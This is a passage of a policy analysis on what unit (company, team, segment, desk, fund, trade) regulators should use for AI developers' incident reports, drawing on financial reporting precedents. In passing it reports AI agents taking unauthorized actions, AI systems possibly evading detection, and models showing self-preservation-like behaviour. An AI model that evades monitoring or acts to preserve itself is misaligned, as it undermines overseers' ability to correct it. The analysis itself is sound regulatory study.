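Suppose reporting by team raises the chance of avoiding a $100 million loss by one percentage point. On average, that is worth 1% of $100 million, or $1 million. The team split costs $460,000 in its first year and passes the test, while the version with history costs $1.06 million and narrowly fails.

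This comparison treats the history as part of a package, but the regulator can leave it out. Rebuilding the past year costs an extra $600,000, so to be worthwhile it would have to raise the chance of avoiding the loss by a further 0.6 percentage points. The history might do that if the regulator could not otherwise tell whether 50 unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks was normal for the infrastructure team. The regulator should skip the history if it would step in at 100 per 100,000 whatever the team's past rate.

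The one-point figure also hides several assumptions, which value-of-information analysis makes explicit. The usual starting point is the value of perfect information:

*value of perfect information = average result when the decision-maker learns the truth before acting − average result of the best action chosen without knowing it*

The value of perfect information sets an upper limit on what further evidence is worth, according to *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a framework for gathering evidence on medical tests. For example, *The cost-effectiveness of a theory-based online health behaviour intervention* put the value of perfect information about a health programme for new UK university students at £39 per student, or £18.3 million across the roughly 465,000 people who started university in 2012. Research into whether the programme was worth funding could not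 justify spending more than that, however good the research was.

The same calculation for Larkfield needs a few more invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the infrastructure team's agents have a serious fault. A fault would have a 20% chance of causing the $100 million loss within a year. Human approval would halve that chance but cost $3 million in slower work.

Without any report, requiring approval would prevent an average loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million = $1 million. That is less than the $3 million cost, so the regulator would not require it. If the regulator knew for certain whether there was a fault, it would require approval only when there was one, preventing an average loss of $10 million at a cost of $3 million, a gain of $7 million. Since there is a fault 10% of the time, perfect information is worth $700,000.

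The regulator in this example reduces the chance of the loss by exactly one point, but the information is worth $700,000 instead of $1 million because acting on it also costs money. If the team figures revealed the fault in only six cases out of ten, with no false alarms, they would be worth $420,000, just under the $428,000 that reporting by team adds to the cost of a company total. Reporting by team would then not pay for itself in the first year, but it would in the second, when the extra cost falls to $128,000.

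The value of information also depends on when it arrives. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* deals with chemical safety tests, which differ in duration, cost and precision, so it calculates the value of perfect information that arrives immediately. A history that took Larkfield six months to rebuild could arrive after the regulator had to decide, and would then be worthless for that decision.

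*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of what frontier development does. That seems right for Larkfield, which has revenue above $500 million and would spend at most about 0.2% of it on the report, even at $1.06 million. Although Larkfield can afford the report, the same staff hours might do more good if it spent them on monitoring the agents.

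### Limits of the calculation

The method works best for losses of a moderate, known size, but the laws on frontier AI mainly address catastrophes. If the possible loss were $100 billion instead of $100 million, a report that reduced the chance of it by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth $1 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of 100 could all defend them. Many would also object to putting a price on mass deaths.

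At $460,000, the team split would break even if it cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by about one in 200,000. Most people who take the risk seriously would accept that it does, but they would accept the same of nearly any report, so the calculation doesn't help them choose between units. It is more useful to ask whether the regulator would learn more from $460,000 spent on a team split, on several extra deployment reports or on an outside inspection. Answering that still requires judgment about which decisions matter most, but it doesn't require putting a dollar value on the catastrophe.

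Finer data can also be noisier, though the doubled rate of unauthorized actions in Larkfield's infrastructure team is probably not due to chance. The team ran twice as many tasks in the first quarter, so if the true rate had stayed constant, about 67 of the 100 actions should have fallen in that quarter. An even split would happen less than once in 1,000 times. This assumes that the actions were independent. The evidence would be much weaker if a quarter's 50 actions came from a few sustained attempts, as most of the actions in AISI's hacking exercise did.

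Suppose the regulator split the infrastructure team into ten equally risky groups, each averaging five unauthorized actions a quarter. Each group would have a 13% chance of recording eight or more in a quarter through luck alone, and there would be a 76% chance that at least one of the ten did. An official who investigated every group with eight or more would therefore spend time in most quarters on groups whose counts were high only by luck. The regulator could combine several quarters before comparing groups, but it would then notice real changes later.

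More data does not correct for incidents the company fails to detect. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems may try to evade detection, so the number of recorded incidents could be well below the true number. If the research team had weaker monitoring than the infrastructure team, part of the gap between their incident rates would come from that difference in monitoring.

Regulators also need time to read the reports. If ten developers each reported on 50 teams every quarter, they would send in 2,000 entries a year, compared with 40 if each reported only a company total. Reading 2,000 entries at an hour each would take one official a full working year, before any follow-up. A new office such as New York's DIGIT might not have an official to spare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also mentions the possibility of reporting fatigue.

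The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to limit the reporting burden by collecting information in two stages. Companies would first have sent a short notification of any large training run or cluster, then answered detailed questions within 30 days. CCIA still thought the quarterly schedule would burden both the companies and the bureau, and proposed reports once or twice a year. It also wanted companies to be able to confirm that a model or cluster they had already reported was still in operation, without describing it again. This would save reading time, but a regulator would need to define what counts as a change. Larkfield's infrastructure team used the same agents in both quarters, so under a rule that covered only new models, it could have confirmed that nothing had changed.

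Detailed reporting can also expose trade secrets. Chan and colleagues rate detailed breakdowns of researchers' time as more sensitive than summaries, because the breakdowns could reveal a company's priorities or weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe a risk outside the company as well. If a developer publicly reported a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors might speed up their own AI research in response. If Larkfield published its task counts by team, they would show that its research agents did over 50% more work in the second quarter.

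Sending the detail only to a regulator reduces this risk but makes the regulator a target for theft. The bureau called its planned data "extremely sensitive" and proposed to receive the quarterly notifications by email, a method CCIA considered inadequate. Federal agencies must generally show that they have procedures to protect confidential information before they can demand it. A decision to use a finer unit should therefore take into account the cost of a secure system as well as the hours developers spend on reporting.

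Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some measures confidentially and publish them as industry-wide totals. These totals protect confidentiality less when very few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

Finally, a finer unit can affect what gets recorded. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices closely, because they might have to disclose what they find. Reporting by team could have the same effect on a manager whose team would be listed separately. Larkfield's infrastructure team could lower its rate by making its agents safer, but it could lower it faster by logging fewer of their actions as unauthorized.

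## Company divisions as the unit in financial accounts

A regulator can avoid much of the reconstruction work by accepting the unit a company already uses to manage its business. US accounting rules have taken this approach since 1998. Investors want to know which parts of a business make money, and a company total can hide this, just as Larkfield's combined rate hid the change in its infrastructure team. Public companies therefore publish separate figures for parts of the business, known as segments, alongside their totals.

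### From industries to divisions

In 1976, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting standards, issued a standard on segments, SFAS 14. The standard required companies to report by industry and by geographic area, according to FASB's *Background information and basis for conclusions*. A company organized by type of customer still had to sort its results into industries, even if its managers never looked at them that way.

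Under SFAS 14, a company could report several businesses as one segment by defining its industry broadly enough. A FASB study of almost 7,000 public companies, described in CFO magazine, found that about 75% said they operated in only one industry segment between 1985 and 1991. Some of them surely did have a single business, so the figure doesn't measure evasion, but analysts complained that SFAS 14 let too many companies describe themselves this way.

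In 1997, FASB replaced its earlier standard on reporting by division, SFAS 14, with SFAS 131, which is now Topic 280 of its collected standards (ASC 280). Under SFAS 131, a company reports results for the divisions that its management uses to run it. Accountants call this the management approach.

Deloitte's *Management Approach to Segment Reporting* quotes FASB's argument that seeing a company "through the eyes of management" helps investors predict what management will do next. FASB also expected publishing the figures to cost little extra, because management already has them. It considered "industry" a subjective term and expected companies to have less room for argument about an existing organization chart.

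The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), whose standards companies use in much of the world outside the United States, adopted the same approach in *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* (2006). Better Regulation's *Adoption of management approach* reproduces the board's reasons. The board expected segments to match companies' internal reports and fit better with the rest of the annual report. It also expected some companies to report more segments and say more about them during the year. Like FASB, it argued that using figures produced for management would make the breakdown cheaper for many companies.

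### How a company arrives at its segments

A company first identifies the person or group that divides resources among its parts and judges how each part performs. The standards call this the chief operating decision maker. It is often the chief executive but can be a committee.

The company then lists its operating segments. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes an operating segment as a component of a business that may earn revenue and incur expenses, including through dealings with other parts of the same company. The company's chief operating decision maker must regularly review the segment's results, and separate financial information about the segment must exist. A new division can qualify before its first sale, but a head office or a research department that earns no revenue usually can't.

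Companies may combine segments that are alike. Grant Thornton's *IFRS 8 Operating Segments* (2016) explains that the segments must have similar economic characteristics, which often produce similar long-term financial performance. They must also have similar products, production processes, customers, distribution methods and regulation. A retailer with two regional chains of similar shops could probably combine them, but it couldn't add its consumer lending business.

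After that come the size tests. A segment needs its own entry if it accounts for at least 10% of any one of three totals:

- the revenue of all the segments, including sales between them;
- the assets of all the segments;
- the profits of all the profitable segments or the losses of all the loss-making ones, whichever sum is larger.

The accounts of SpaceX, the rocket company, show how the profit test works. SpaceX bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares in June. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* lists its three segments as Space, Connectivity (mainly satellite internet) and AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Connectivity made an operating profit of $1.19 billion, AI lost $2.47 billion and the company as a whole lost $1.94 billion, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. If every cost belonged to one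 of the three segments, Space lost about $0.66 billion.

The two losses add up to $3.13 billion, which is more than the $1.19 billion profit. On these figures, a segment would pass with a profit or loss of at least $313 million, and all three do.

The segments with their own entries must together bring in at least 75% of the company's revenue from outside customers. If they fall short, the company has to add smaller segments until they do. The remaining segments go into a category called "all other", although a company can give a small segment its own entry if it thinks readers would find it useful.

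FASB also decided that companies should measure each segment's results the way the chief operating decision maker sees them, as IASB's *Basis for Conclusions in SFAS 131* (2006) records. For example, a company might leave head-office costs out of its segments' profits. It must then reconcile the segment totals with its main accounts, so that readers can see what it left out.

When a company changes its divisions, the new figures can't be compared with last year's, so SFAS 131 requires the company to restate earlier periods using the new divisions unless this is impracticable. A company that doesn't restate must report the current year under both the old and the new divisions, again unless this is impracticable. IFRS 8 has a similar exemption if the information is unavailable and would cost too much to develop. Under both standards, a company therefore bears some cost to reconstruct figures,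 but only when it changes its structure.

### What happened after the change

*An analysis of segment disclosures under SFAS No. 131* found that over two thirds of the US companies in its sample redefined their main operating segments when the standard took effect. More companies provided segment information, and they disclosed more items for each segment.

The same study found that companies became more likely to name individual countries instead of broad regions, but far fewer reported earnings by geographic area. SFAS 131 no longer required those earnings from companies that were organized on another basis. An investor who had followed a company's profits in Asia could therefore lose those figures if the company was organized by product.

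When reporting changes after a new rule, it is hard to separate the rule's effect from changes in the companies. SFAS 131 made this easier by requiring companies to restate earlier figures. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131* compared companies' original figures for the last year under SFAS 14 with their restated figures for the same year. The companies and the year were the same, so the difference came from the standard. The restated figures included more segments and more detail.

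An article from the time in the Journal of Accountancy described some companies waiting to see what others did, hoping to find creative ways around certain requirements of the new rule. In 2001 Robert Bayless, an SEC chief accountant, said his staff were concerned that too many companies had not responded adequately. IAS Plus' *Implementation of a 'management approach' to segment definition* (2001) reproduces his speech.

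Later official reviews were broadly favourable. A review published in January 2013 by the Financial Accounting Foundation, which oversees FASB, found that Statement 131 generally achieves its purpose, although some stakeholders suggested improvements (press release, *FAF Review Team Concludes FASB Statement 131 on Segment Reporting Generally Achieves*, 2013). In July 2013 the IASB said that IFRS 8 was "generally functioning as anticipated".

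The IASB's review supports the original argument about cost. IAS Plus' *IASB completes Post-implementation Review of IFRS 8* (2013) lists among the review's main results that incremental costs were low and that the companies preparing the reports generally agreed the standard worked well. These findings deserve some caution because the IASB was reviewing its own standard, the Foundation was reviewing the work of a board it oversees, and companies have reasons to like a rule that lets them choose the categories.

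The Accountant reports that the European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU regulator, found less improvement, concluding that IFRS 8 produced a fairly similar level of information to the previous international standard, IAS 14. One likely reason is that IAS 14 had also begun to use companies' internal organization after a 1997 revision. European companies therefore had less to change than American ones, whose large changes came from replacing industry segments. A regulator that already receives data organized roughly as a developer organizes itself should expect a smaller gain.

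### Comparability and hidden results

Two companies in the same business can have different divisions, and under the management approach their reports will differ too. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131* notes that critics thought the standard made reports less comparable and less reliable. The problem would be worse in AI, where a regulator may want to compare only a handful of developers. If one developer ran its internal agents as a separate division and another included them in a general engineering division, the regulator couldn't compare the two developers' internal use.

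Defenders of the management approach can reply that industry segments weren't very comparable either, since each company decided where one industry ended and the next began. According to the Journal of Accountancy, SFAS 131 also requires every company, even one with a single segment, to make certain company-wide disclosures about its products and services, geographic areas and major customers. These give investors a minimum set of figures to compare, but, as the missing earnings by area showed, they omit some of what segment reports include.

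A more serious objection is that managers can choose segments to hide bad results, or very good ones that would attract competitors. They can combine a weak division with a strong one and argue that the two are similar. They can also stop showing a division separately in the regular reports to the chief operating decision maker, then argue that it is no longer an operating segment.

In finance, managers who give up a useful breakdown may put money into the wrong division, which gives them a reason to keep it. The management approach might lack this protection in AI safety. If Larkfield's chief executive stopped receiving team-by-team counts of unauthorized actions, the company might lose little in the short run, while much of the potential harm would fall on other people. If the chief executive had never received the counts, a rule based on management's own reports would not require the company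 to disclose them.

Technology has also made it harder to determine what management reviews. The Journal of Accountancy lists changes in technology among the challenges that the 2013 US review found. An executive who once received a printed monthly report can now open figures for almost any part of the company on a screen. Treating all the available figures as reviewed would create too many segments, but counting only those the executive opens would make the unit depend on that person's reading habits. A rule for AI developers would work better if it named a particular report, such as the one that goes to the board each quarter.

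FASB amended its rules in November 2023 through ASU 2023-07, mainly because investors wanted to know more about segments' expenses. Many companies had reported a segment's revenue and profit but little about its expenses. A company must now disclose the significant expenses that it regularly reports to its chief operating decision maker and includes in the segment's profit or loss. It must also give that person's title and provide most of the yearly segment information in its quarterly reports. A company with only one segment must make all the same disclosures.

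FASB required more detail about each segment but did not change how companies identify segments, combine them or apply the size tests. This mattered most for single-segment companies, whose investors could now get a breakdown of costs without anyone having to prove that the company had several divisions. A safety regulator could likewise ask a developer that reports as a single unit to include more detail in its one entry.

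### Testing AI activities by size

Larkfield divides its computing power among five activities, with shares invented for this example. A regulator that applied the 10% test from financial accounts to compute would get the following result.

| Activity | Share of compute | Own entry at 10%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public products | 55% | Yes |
| Internal agents | 25% | Yes |
| Training | 12% | Yes |
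| Safety research | 5% | No |
| Evaluation | 3% | No |

The three activities that pass use 92% of the compute, so a 75% test would not add any others. Safety research and evaluation, which use the remaining 8%, would go into "all other". Evaluation uses only 3%, but it includes the tests that show whether a model has become dangerous, and Larkfield may use the results to decide whether to release a model. The size test works for investors because a division with 3% of a company's revenue, assets and profits usually has little effect on what the company is worth. An activity's compute has no similar link to the harm that could follow if a developer did it badly.

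The combined figure could also hide a large cut. If Larkfield reduced safety research from 5% to 1% of its compute and raised evaluation from 3% to 7%, "all other" would stay at 8%.

An activity can lose its entry because another activity has grown. Suppose Larkfield uses 100 units of compute and then expands its public products from 55 units to 95, leaving everything else unchanged. Training still uses 12 units, but its share falls from 12% to 8.6% of the new total of 140, so it would lose its entry.

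Changing the thresholds would help only a little. With a 5% threshold, safety research would just qualify, but evaluation still would not. Raising the 75% requirement to 95% would have the same effect, since adding safety research brings the total to 97%. It would be simpler for the regulator to name evaluation and safety research in the rule and require an entry for each, whatever its size.

A literal reading of the accounting rules would remove even more. Training, safety research and evaluation earn no revenue, so they would probably not count as operating segments. Internal agents might count if Larkfield charged its teams for using them, because sales between parts of a company can count as revenue. Otherwise, Larkfield might have a single segment for its whole business.

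The accounting test's use of alternative measures is worth keeping. A division can qualify for its own entry on revenue, assets or profit, so a small division with a huge loss is still reported separately. A safety rule could likewise let a team qualify on either a measure of activity, such as its share of agent tasks, or a measure of trouble, such as its share of unauthorized actions. In the quarter when the infrastructure team's rate of unauthorized actions doubled, its share of internal agent tasks fell from 10% to 3.4%. A 10% test based on tasks alone would have dropped the team when the regulator most needed to see its figures. The team would still have qualified on unauthorized actions, because it was responsible for 50 of the 64 that quarter, or 78%.

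Evaluation would fail both measures if it used little compute and caused no incidents. That is another reason to name it in the rule.

Restating past periods could create a further gap. If Larkfield moved evaluation into its public products division next year, it would restate this year's share for that division as 58%. The regulator would have a consistent series for public products, but evaluation would no longer appear separately in either the new figures or the restated ones. The original report would still show evaluation's 3%, but the regulator would have no later figure to compare it with. SFAS 131 requires a year of figures under both the old and new structures only when the company doesn't restate past periods. A safety regulator could require them after every reorganization.

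### AI developers' own accounts

By December 2026, some AI developers had begun to publish segment figures or had at least filed to sell shares. SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, is dated 20 May. Listed companies also report quarterly, and SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers the three months to 30 September.

How large a division appears in a company's accounts depends on the measure used. AI brought in only 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, the smallest share of its three segments. But according to Hargreaves Lansdown, it accounted for 61% of capital spending that year, the largest share, and 76% in the first quarter of 2026.

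The AI segment combines the Grok language model, the social network X and data centres. Its first-quarter loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million therefore doesn't show how much was spent on training Grok and how much on running X. The combined figures may be enough for an investor who wants to know whether the AI business as a whole is worth its cost. A safety regulator would learn from them that the company was building a great deal of computing capacity, but not what the capacity was for.

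Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, a description that leaves out larger groups that contain an AI developer, such as SpaceX.

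Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. This company-wide figure shows how quickly spending grew, but not whether the extra compute went to customers, training or Anthropic's own agents. Accounting rules would require a split by segment only if Anthropic ran these as separate businesses, but these activities are more likely to be different uses of the same computers.

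OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. In a confidential filing, the SEC sees a draft of the accounts before the public does.

In 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, moved DeepMind, an AI research group, out of "Other Bets", its segment for newer businesses, and into company-level costs that belong to no segment. It restated earlier periods to match. This was reasonable under the accounting rules because DeepMind's research served several parts of the company, but a regulator would not find the cost of frontier research in any of the segments.

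Securities filings also describe risks in words. Outlook India reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of models behaving in ways that resemble self-preservation, and of AI-assisted research advancing capabilities faster than the company can develop safety measures. These warnings concern the whole company and don't have to identify a model, a deployment or a team. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* argues that existing SEC rules already require much of what frontier developers should disclose, although they don't specifically address modern AI risks. The legal standard is whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important when deciding whether to buy shares. By that standard, Larkfield's altered monitoring log could be too minor to appear in its accounts, even if it mattered a great deal to a safety regulator.

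## Legal entities, trading desks, funds and trades in financial supervision

Financial supervisors need to know whether one firm's failure would bring down others, or whether a group of traders is breaking the law. Figures for a company's main divisions are often enough for investors, but they rarely show either of these things. Since the 2008 crisis, supervisors have built reporting systems around legal entities, trading desks, funds and individual trades. In several cases they later changed the unit or required less data, so these systems also show what can go wrong.

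### Legal entities and banking groups

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the firms that had lent to it or traded with it struggled to work out how much they stood to lose. According to the US Office of Financial Research, which supplies regulators with data on financial risk, this was partly because the industry had no common standard for identifying companies and linking data about them.

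Lehman was a group of many legal entities. A bank might have lent money to one, signed derivatives contracts with a second and held bonds issued by a third, with each deal recorded in a different computer system and the names spelled differently in each. To find its total exposure, the bank had to match the names and then work out which entities belonged to Lehman. It also needed to know its exposure to each entity, because a creditor generally claims against the entity that owes the money, and some Lehman entities had more left to pay out than others. Supervisors had the same problem across every bank.

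The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators from major economies, responded with the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each legal entity that takes part in financial transactions. Each code has a public record containing reference data, such as the entity's name, address and basic ownership (FSB, 2012). Since 2017 the system has also collected the identities of an entity's parent companies, so that users can find the group it belongs to.

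An entity typically pays less than $100 a year to keep its code, and more than two million entities have one. The FSB also expected the code to save firms money by reducing their need for tailored systems to reconcile different names for the same entity. But the code contains no information about loans or trades, so while it makes exposures easier to add up once they have been collected, a bank with poor records of what it is owed will still get the wrong total.

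In January 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published BCBS 239, a set of principles on how the largest banks should gather and report risk data. The committee expects a bank to use several units, totalling its risks across the whole group and also breaking them down by business line, legal entity, type of asset, industry and region, at short notice if there is a crisis.

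Banks have found this very hard. The first group had until January 2016 to comply, and supervisors' assessments after that deadline found only one bank that fully did, according to A-Team Insight. Risk.net's *Banks struggle with BCBS 239 implementation* put the number at three at the end of 2017. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* put it at zero at the end of 2018 and attributed this to the difficulty of building the necessary data systems. The committee's latest count, from assessments made in 2022, is two out of 31 banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023).

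These counts may make the banks look worse than they are. *Regulators bristle at slow progress on BCBS 239* explains that supervisors grade each principle from 1 to 4, and that a bank scoring 3, or "largely compliant", on even one principle is left out of the count. The fall from three to none could also mean that supervisors became stricter. Still, the Basel Committee (2023) found that most of the banks had significant work left, seven years after it had expected them to comply.

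Judging by the banks' experience, a regulator would probably do better to name a few breakdowns in advance and check that AI developers can produce them than to ask for the same flexibility to produce any breakdown on request. Developers might manage that flexibility better than banks, since they are younger and have fewer old systems to connect.

### Trading desks

The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars US banks from most proprietary trading, meaning short-term trades with the bank's own money. Banks may still make markets for customers, which means standing ready to buy and sell a security and holding some of it in the meantime.

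A speculator and a market maker can both hold $300 million of the same bond, so supervisors needed to know why a particular group of traders held it. A bank-wide total could hide the reason, because the bank's net position would be zero if one desk bought the bonds as a bet while another had sold customers the same amount without yet owning it.

Five federal agencies wrote the detailed Volcker Rule regulations in 2013 and chose the trading desk as the unit. They defined it as the "smallest discrete unit of organization" that buys or sells financial instruments for the bank's own trading account. Using such a small unit made it harder to hide a speculative desk inside a larger, legitimate business.

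Banks with large trading operations had to calculate seven sets of measurements for each desk, every trading day:

- the desk's risk limits and how much of them it used;
- its sensitivity to changes in factors such as interest rates;
- value at risk, an estimate of the loss that the desk should exceed only on rare days, with a second version for stressed markets;
- the sources of its profits and losses;
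- how quickly it turned over its holdings;
- how long it had held them;
- how much of its trading was with customers.

Each measurement is weak evidence on its own. A desk that holds bonds for months might be speculating, or it might deal in bonds that few people want to buy. Supervisors could use the figures to pick out unusual desks and then ask questions, but they could not use them to prove that a trade was illegal.

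The definition caused trouble because "smallest" is open to interpretation. Either two people who trade together within a larger group or the whole group might count as a desk. Banks complained that the wording pushed them toward desks smaller than the ones they managed, so they had to produce daily figures for units that existed mainly to satisfy the rule.

In 2019 the agencies replaced the definition. A desk must now follow a well-defined business strategy and be organized so that managers can set and monitor its limits. It must also trade in a coordinated way, operate under joint limits, report to management as a unit and book its trades together. A bank that already defines desks under the rules on capital for trading losses can use those desks instead. The new definition resembles the management approach in segment reporting, but the agencies specified features that an examiner can check.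 If two groups had separate limits and separate books, a bank that claimed they were one desk would have to explain why.

The agencies also dropped the sensitivities, stressed value at risk and the age of holdings, and replaced the turnover and customer measurements with simpler data on positions and transaction volumes. The reporting threshold rose from $10 billion of trading assets and liabilities to $20 billion, and the largest banks moved from monthly to quarterly reports. The agencies estimated that banks would submit about two thirds fewer data items and 94% less data in total.

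The regulators said they cut some measurements because the first years of reports had shown that these weren't useful enough to justify the work. It is hard to judge what the desk reports achieved, because several large banks had closed their openly proprietary desks before the reporting began. The reports are also confidential, so outsiders can't see how often supervisors found a real violation by following up an odd figure.

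The desk is the most similar of the four units to a team in an AI company, since both are internal groups that a company can reorganize when it likes. The agencies kept the desk as the unit in 2019 and saved most of the work by asking for less information about each one. A regulator that found reports on AI teams too expensive could likewise ask for less about each team before switching to another unit.

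### Funds

Before 2008, hedge funds and other private funds mostly did not have to file detailed federal reports. Congress then told the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, to collect data on whether these funds posed risks to the financial system. The agencies adopted Form PF, a confidential report, in 2011. The investment adviser, the company that manages the funds, files the form, but most of the detail describes individual funds, including their size, borrowing, trading positions and main counterparties.

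The filing threshold for Form PF applies to the adviser. According to the SEC's *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), an adviser must file if it and its related companies together manage at least $150 million in private funds. Advisers with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter and give more detail on their larger funds.

It isn't always clear what counts as one fund. In a master-feeder arrangement, investors put money into several feeder funds, often for tax reasons, and the feeders invest it through a single master fund that does the trading. In a parallel structure, separate funds follow much the same strategy. An adviser might think of either arrangement as one pool of money, though it consists of several legal entities.

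For years advisers could report linked funds together or separately, as long as they did so consistently throughout Form PF. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The SEC and CFTC Overhaul Form PF* traces this choice to the SEC's concern in 2011 about the burden of prescribing one approach. Advisers could follow their own records, as Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Ratchets Up Form PF Again* points out, which kept down the cost of reconstructing data.

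Reporting funds together also hid risk. In an invented example, investors have put $900 million into one fund, which borrows nothing, and $100 million into a parallel fund, which borrows $500 million. Reported together, the funds have borrowed 50 cents for each dollar of investors' money, and their combined assets of $1.5 billion could lose two thirds of their value before the lenders lost anything. But the second fund has borrowed $5 for each dollar of investors' money, so a 17% fall in its assets would wipe out its investors. Any further losses would fall on its lenders, and the first fund's money wouldn't protect them if they had no claim on it.

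In February 2024 the two commissions ended the choice and required advisers to report nearly every linked fund separately. They made an exception for a feeder that holds only cash, short-term US government debt and its stake in one master fund, because a separate entry would add no new information about its exposures.

Advisers still add linked funds together to see whether they reach a reporting threshold, according to Schulte Roth & Zabel's *The SEC and CFTC Overhaul Form PF* (2024). Otherwise an adviser could split one large fund into several small ones and report less. But if a feeder fund invests $1 billion in a master fund, adding the two would count the same money twice and give $2 billion. The adviser therefore ignores the feeder's stake in the master when testing whether the arrangement is large enough for the more detailed reports.

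#### What Form PF costs

The SEC's *Paperwork Reduction Act Supporting Statement* estimates the average hours each filing takes. The table compares the estimates approved in July 2024 with those for a shorter form that the commissions proposed in April 2026. Liquidity funds are private funds that resemble money market funds.

| Adviser | Filings a year | Hours per filing, 2024 estimate | Hours per filing, 2026 proposal |
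| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller private fund adviser | 1 | 22 | 18 |
| Large hedge fund adviser | 4 | 176 | 123 |
| Large liquidity fund adviser | 4 | 86 | 82 |
| Large private equity adviser | 1 | 145 | 141 |

A large hedge fund adviser's first filing takes longer, at 380 hours on the 2024 estimate and 270 under the proposal. The SEC expects programmers to do about 40% of the work, mainly setting up systems and automating reports.

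The shorter form reduces the estimated hours for a large hedge fund adviser's quarterly filing by 30%, but the estimated cost rises from $56,496 to $58,425 because the SEC raised its assumed pay rates. The average works out at $475 an hour, up from $321. At the new rate, the old 176 hours would cost $83,600. Comparisons of reporting costs across years should therefore start with the hours.

The SEC's rate of $475 is also more than double the invented rate of $200 in the Larkfield example. At $475, Larkfield's report by team would cost about $1.09 million in its first year instead of $460,000, so it would no longer pass a test in which the report is valued at $1 million.

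The SEC's figures are seriously limited as a guide to choosing a unit because they are averages per adviser. An adviser with two simple funds and one with 40 linked funds can have the same estimate. The proposal also changes many parts of the form at once, so the 53 hours saved each quarter don't show how much of the work came from separating linked funds.

The reporting burden depends heavily on the coverage trigger. The SEC expects large hedge fund advisers to spend a combined 282,200 fewer hours a year on regular filings. If the number of advisers fell from 556 to 222 and each filing still took 176 hours, the saving would be about 235,000 hours, or 83% of the total. The shorter form accounts for the other 47,000. Some of the drop in the number of advisers reflects newer data on how many there are.

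#### The rule that hasn't taken effect

The 2024 amendments to Form PF were due to apply from 12 March 2025. The CFTC and SEC moved the date to June 2025, then October 2025, then October 2026. Their *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026), dated 31 August, moved it again, to 1 July 2027. Until then, advisers can use the older form and still choose how to report linked funds.

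The CFTC and SEC proposed loosening the requirement to report feeder funds separately. Filers had objected that separate reporting requires many more data points about many more entities and doesn't reflect how advisers manage the risk of these funds. Under the commissions' *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers* (2026), an adviser would not have to report a feeder fund separately if the feeder held no more than 5% of its gross assets outside the master fund, cash and short-term government debt. The commissions chose 5% because other parts of the form use it as the threshold for a significant exposure. They also asked whether to let advisers choose freely between separate and combined reporting again.

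The proposal would also let advisers use reasonable estimates that fit their existing internal practices to report indirect investments, which a fund holds through other funds (Mayer Brown, 2026). Large hedge fund advisers could also describe the industries they invest in with shorter, less specific codes. Both changes would move the form back toward records that advisers already keep.

The commissions acknowledge that many advisers may already have done much of the initial work on new reporting systems to meet the earlier deadlines. Some of that work will be wasted if the proposal passes. The delays also leave supervisors without the data if a market crisis comes in the meantime. FindKnowDo's *CFTC and SEC Extend Form PF Compliance Deadline* reports that Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the third extension on the grounds that the SEC was delaying the amendments for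 as long as it took to undo them.

The proposal would also raise the threshold for large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. About 65% fewer advisers would qualify, but those remaining would still hold 81% of the hedge fund assets that SEC-registered advisers report, down from 92%. The commissions could compare this with other thresholds, such as $20 billion, which would reduce coverage to 74%. They warned that if the threshold were too high, the remaining advisers might no longer represent the range of hedge fund strategies, and supervisors might miss new trends.

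### Trades

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. SEC and CFTC staff took almost five months to publish their full account of it. Orders had passed through many brokers and exchanges, which kept separate records in different formats, and staff had to piece these records together.

The SEC responded in 2012 by ordering the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers orders in US-listed shares and options. Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order, including when a broker received it, where the broker sent it, any change or cancellation, and any resulting trade. The system links these steps to each other and to a code for the customer. It handles hundreds of billions of records a day.

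A supervisor with trade-level data can group it afterwards by customer, broker, share or minute. The SEC's staff used the audit trail in 2021 to study that January's surge in shares of the video game retailer GameStop. They found that fewer than 10,000 accounts a day were trading the shares at the start of the month, and nearly 900,000 on 27 January. From volume figures alone, they could not have told whether the trading came from a crowd of small investors or a few very active funds. Supervisors can also follow one customer who trades through several brokers, which helps them detect market manipulation because each broker might see only a part of the pattern that looks harmless.

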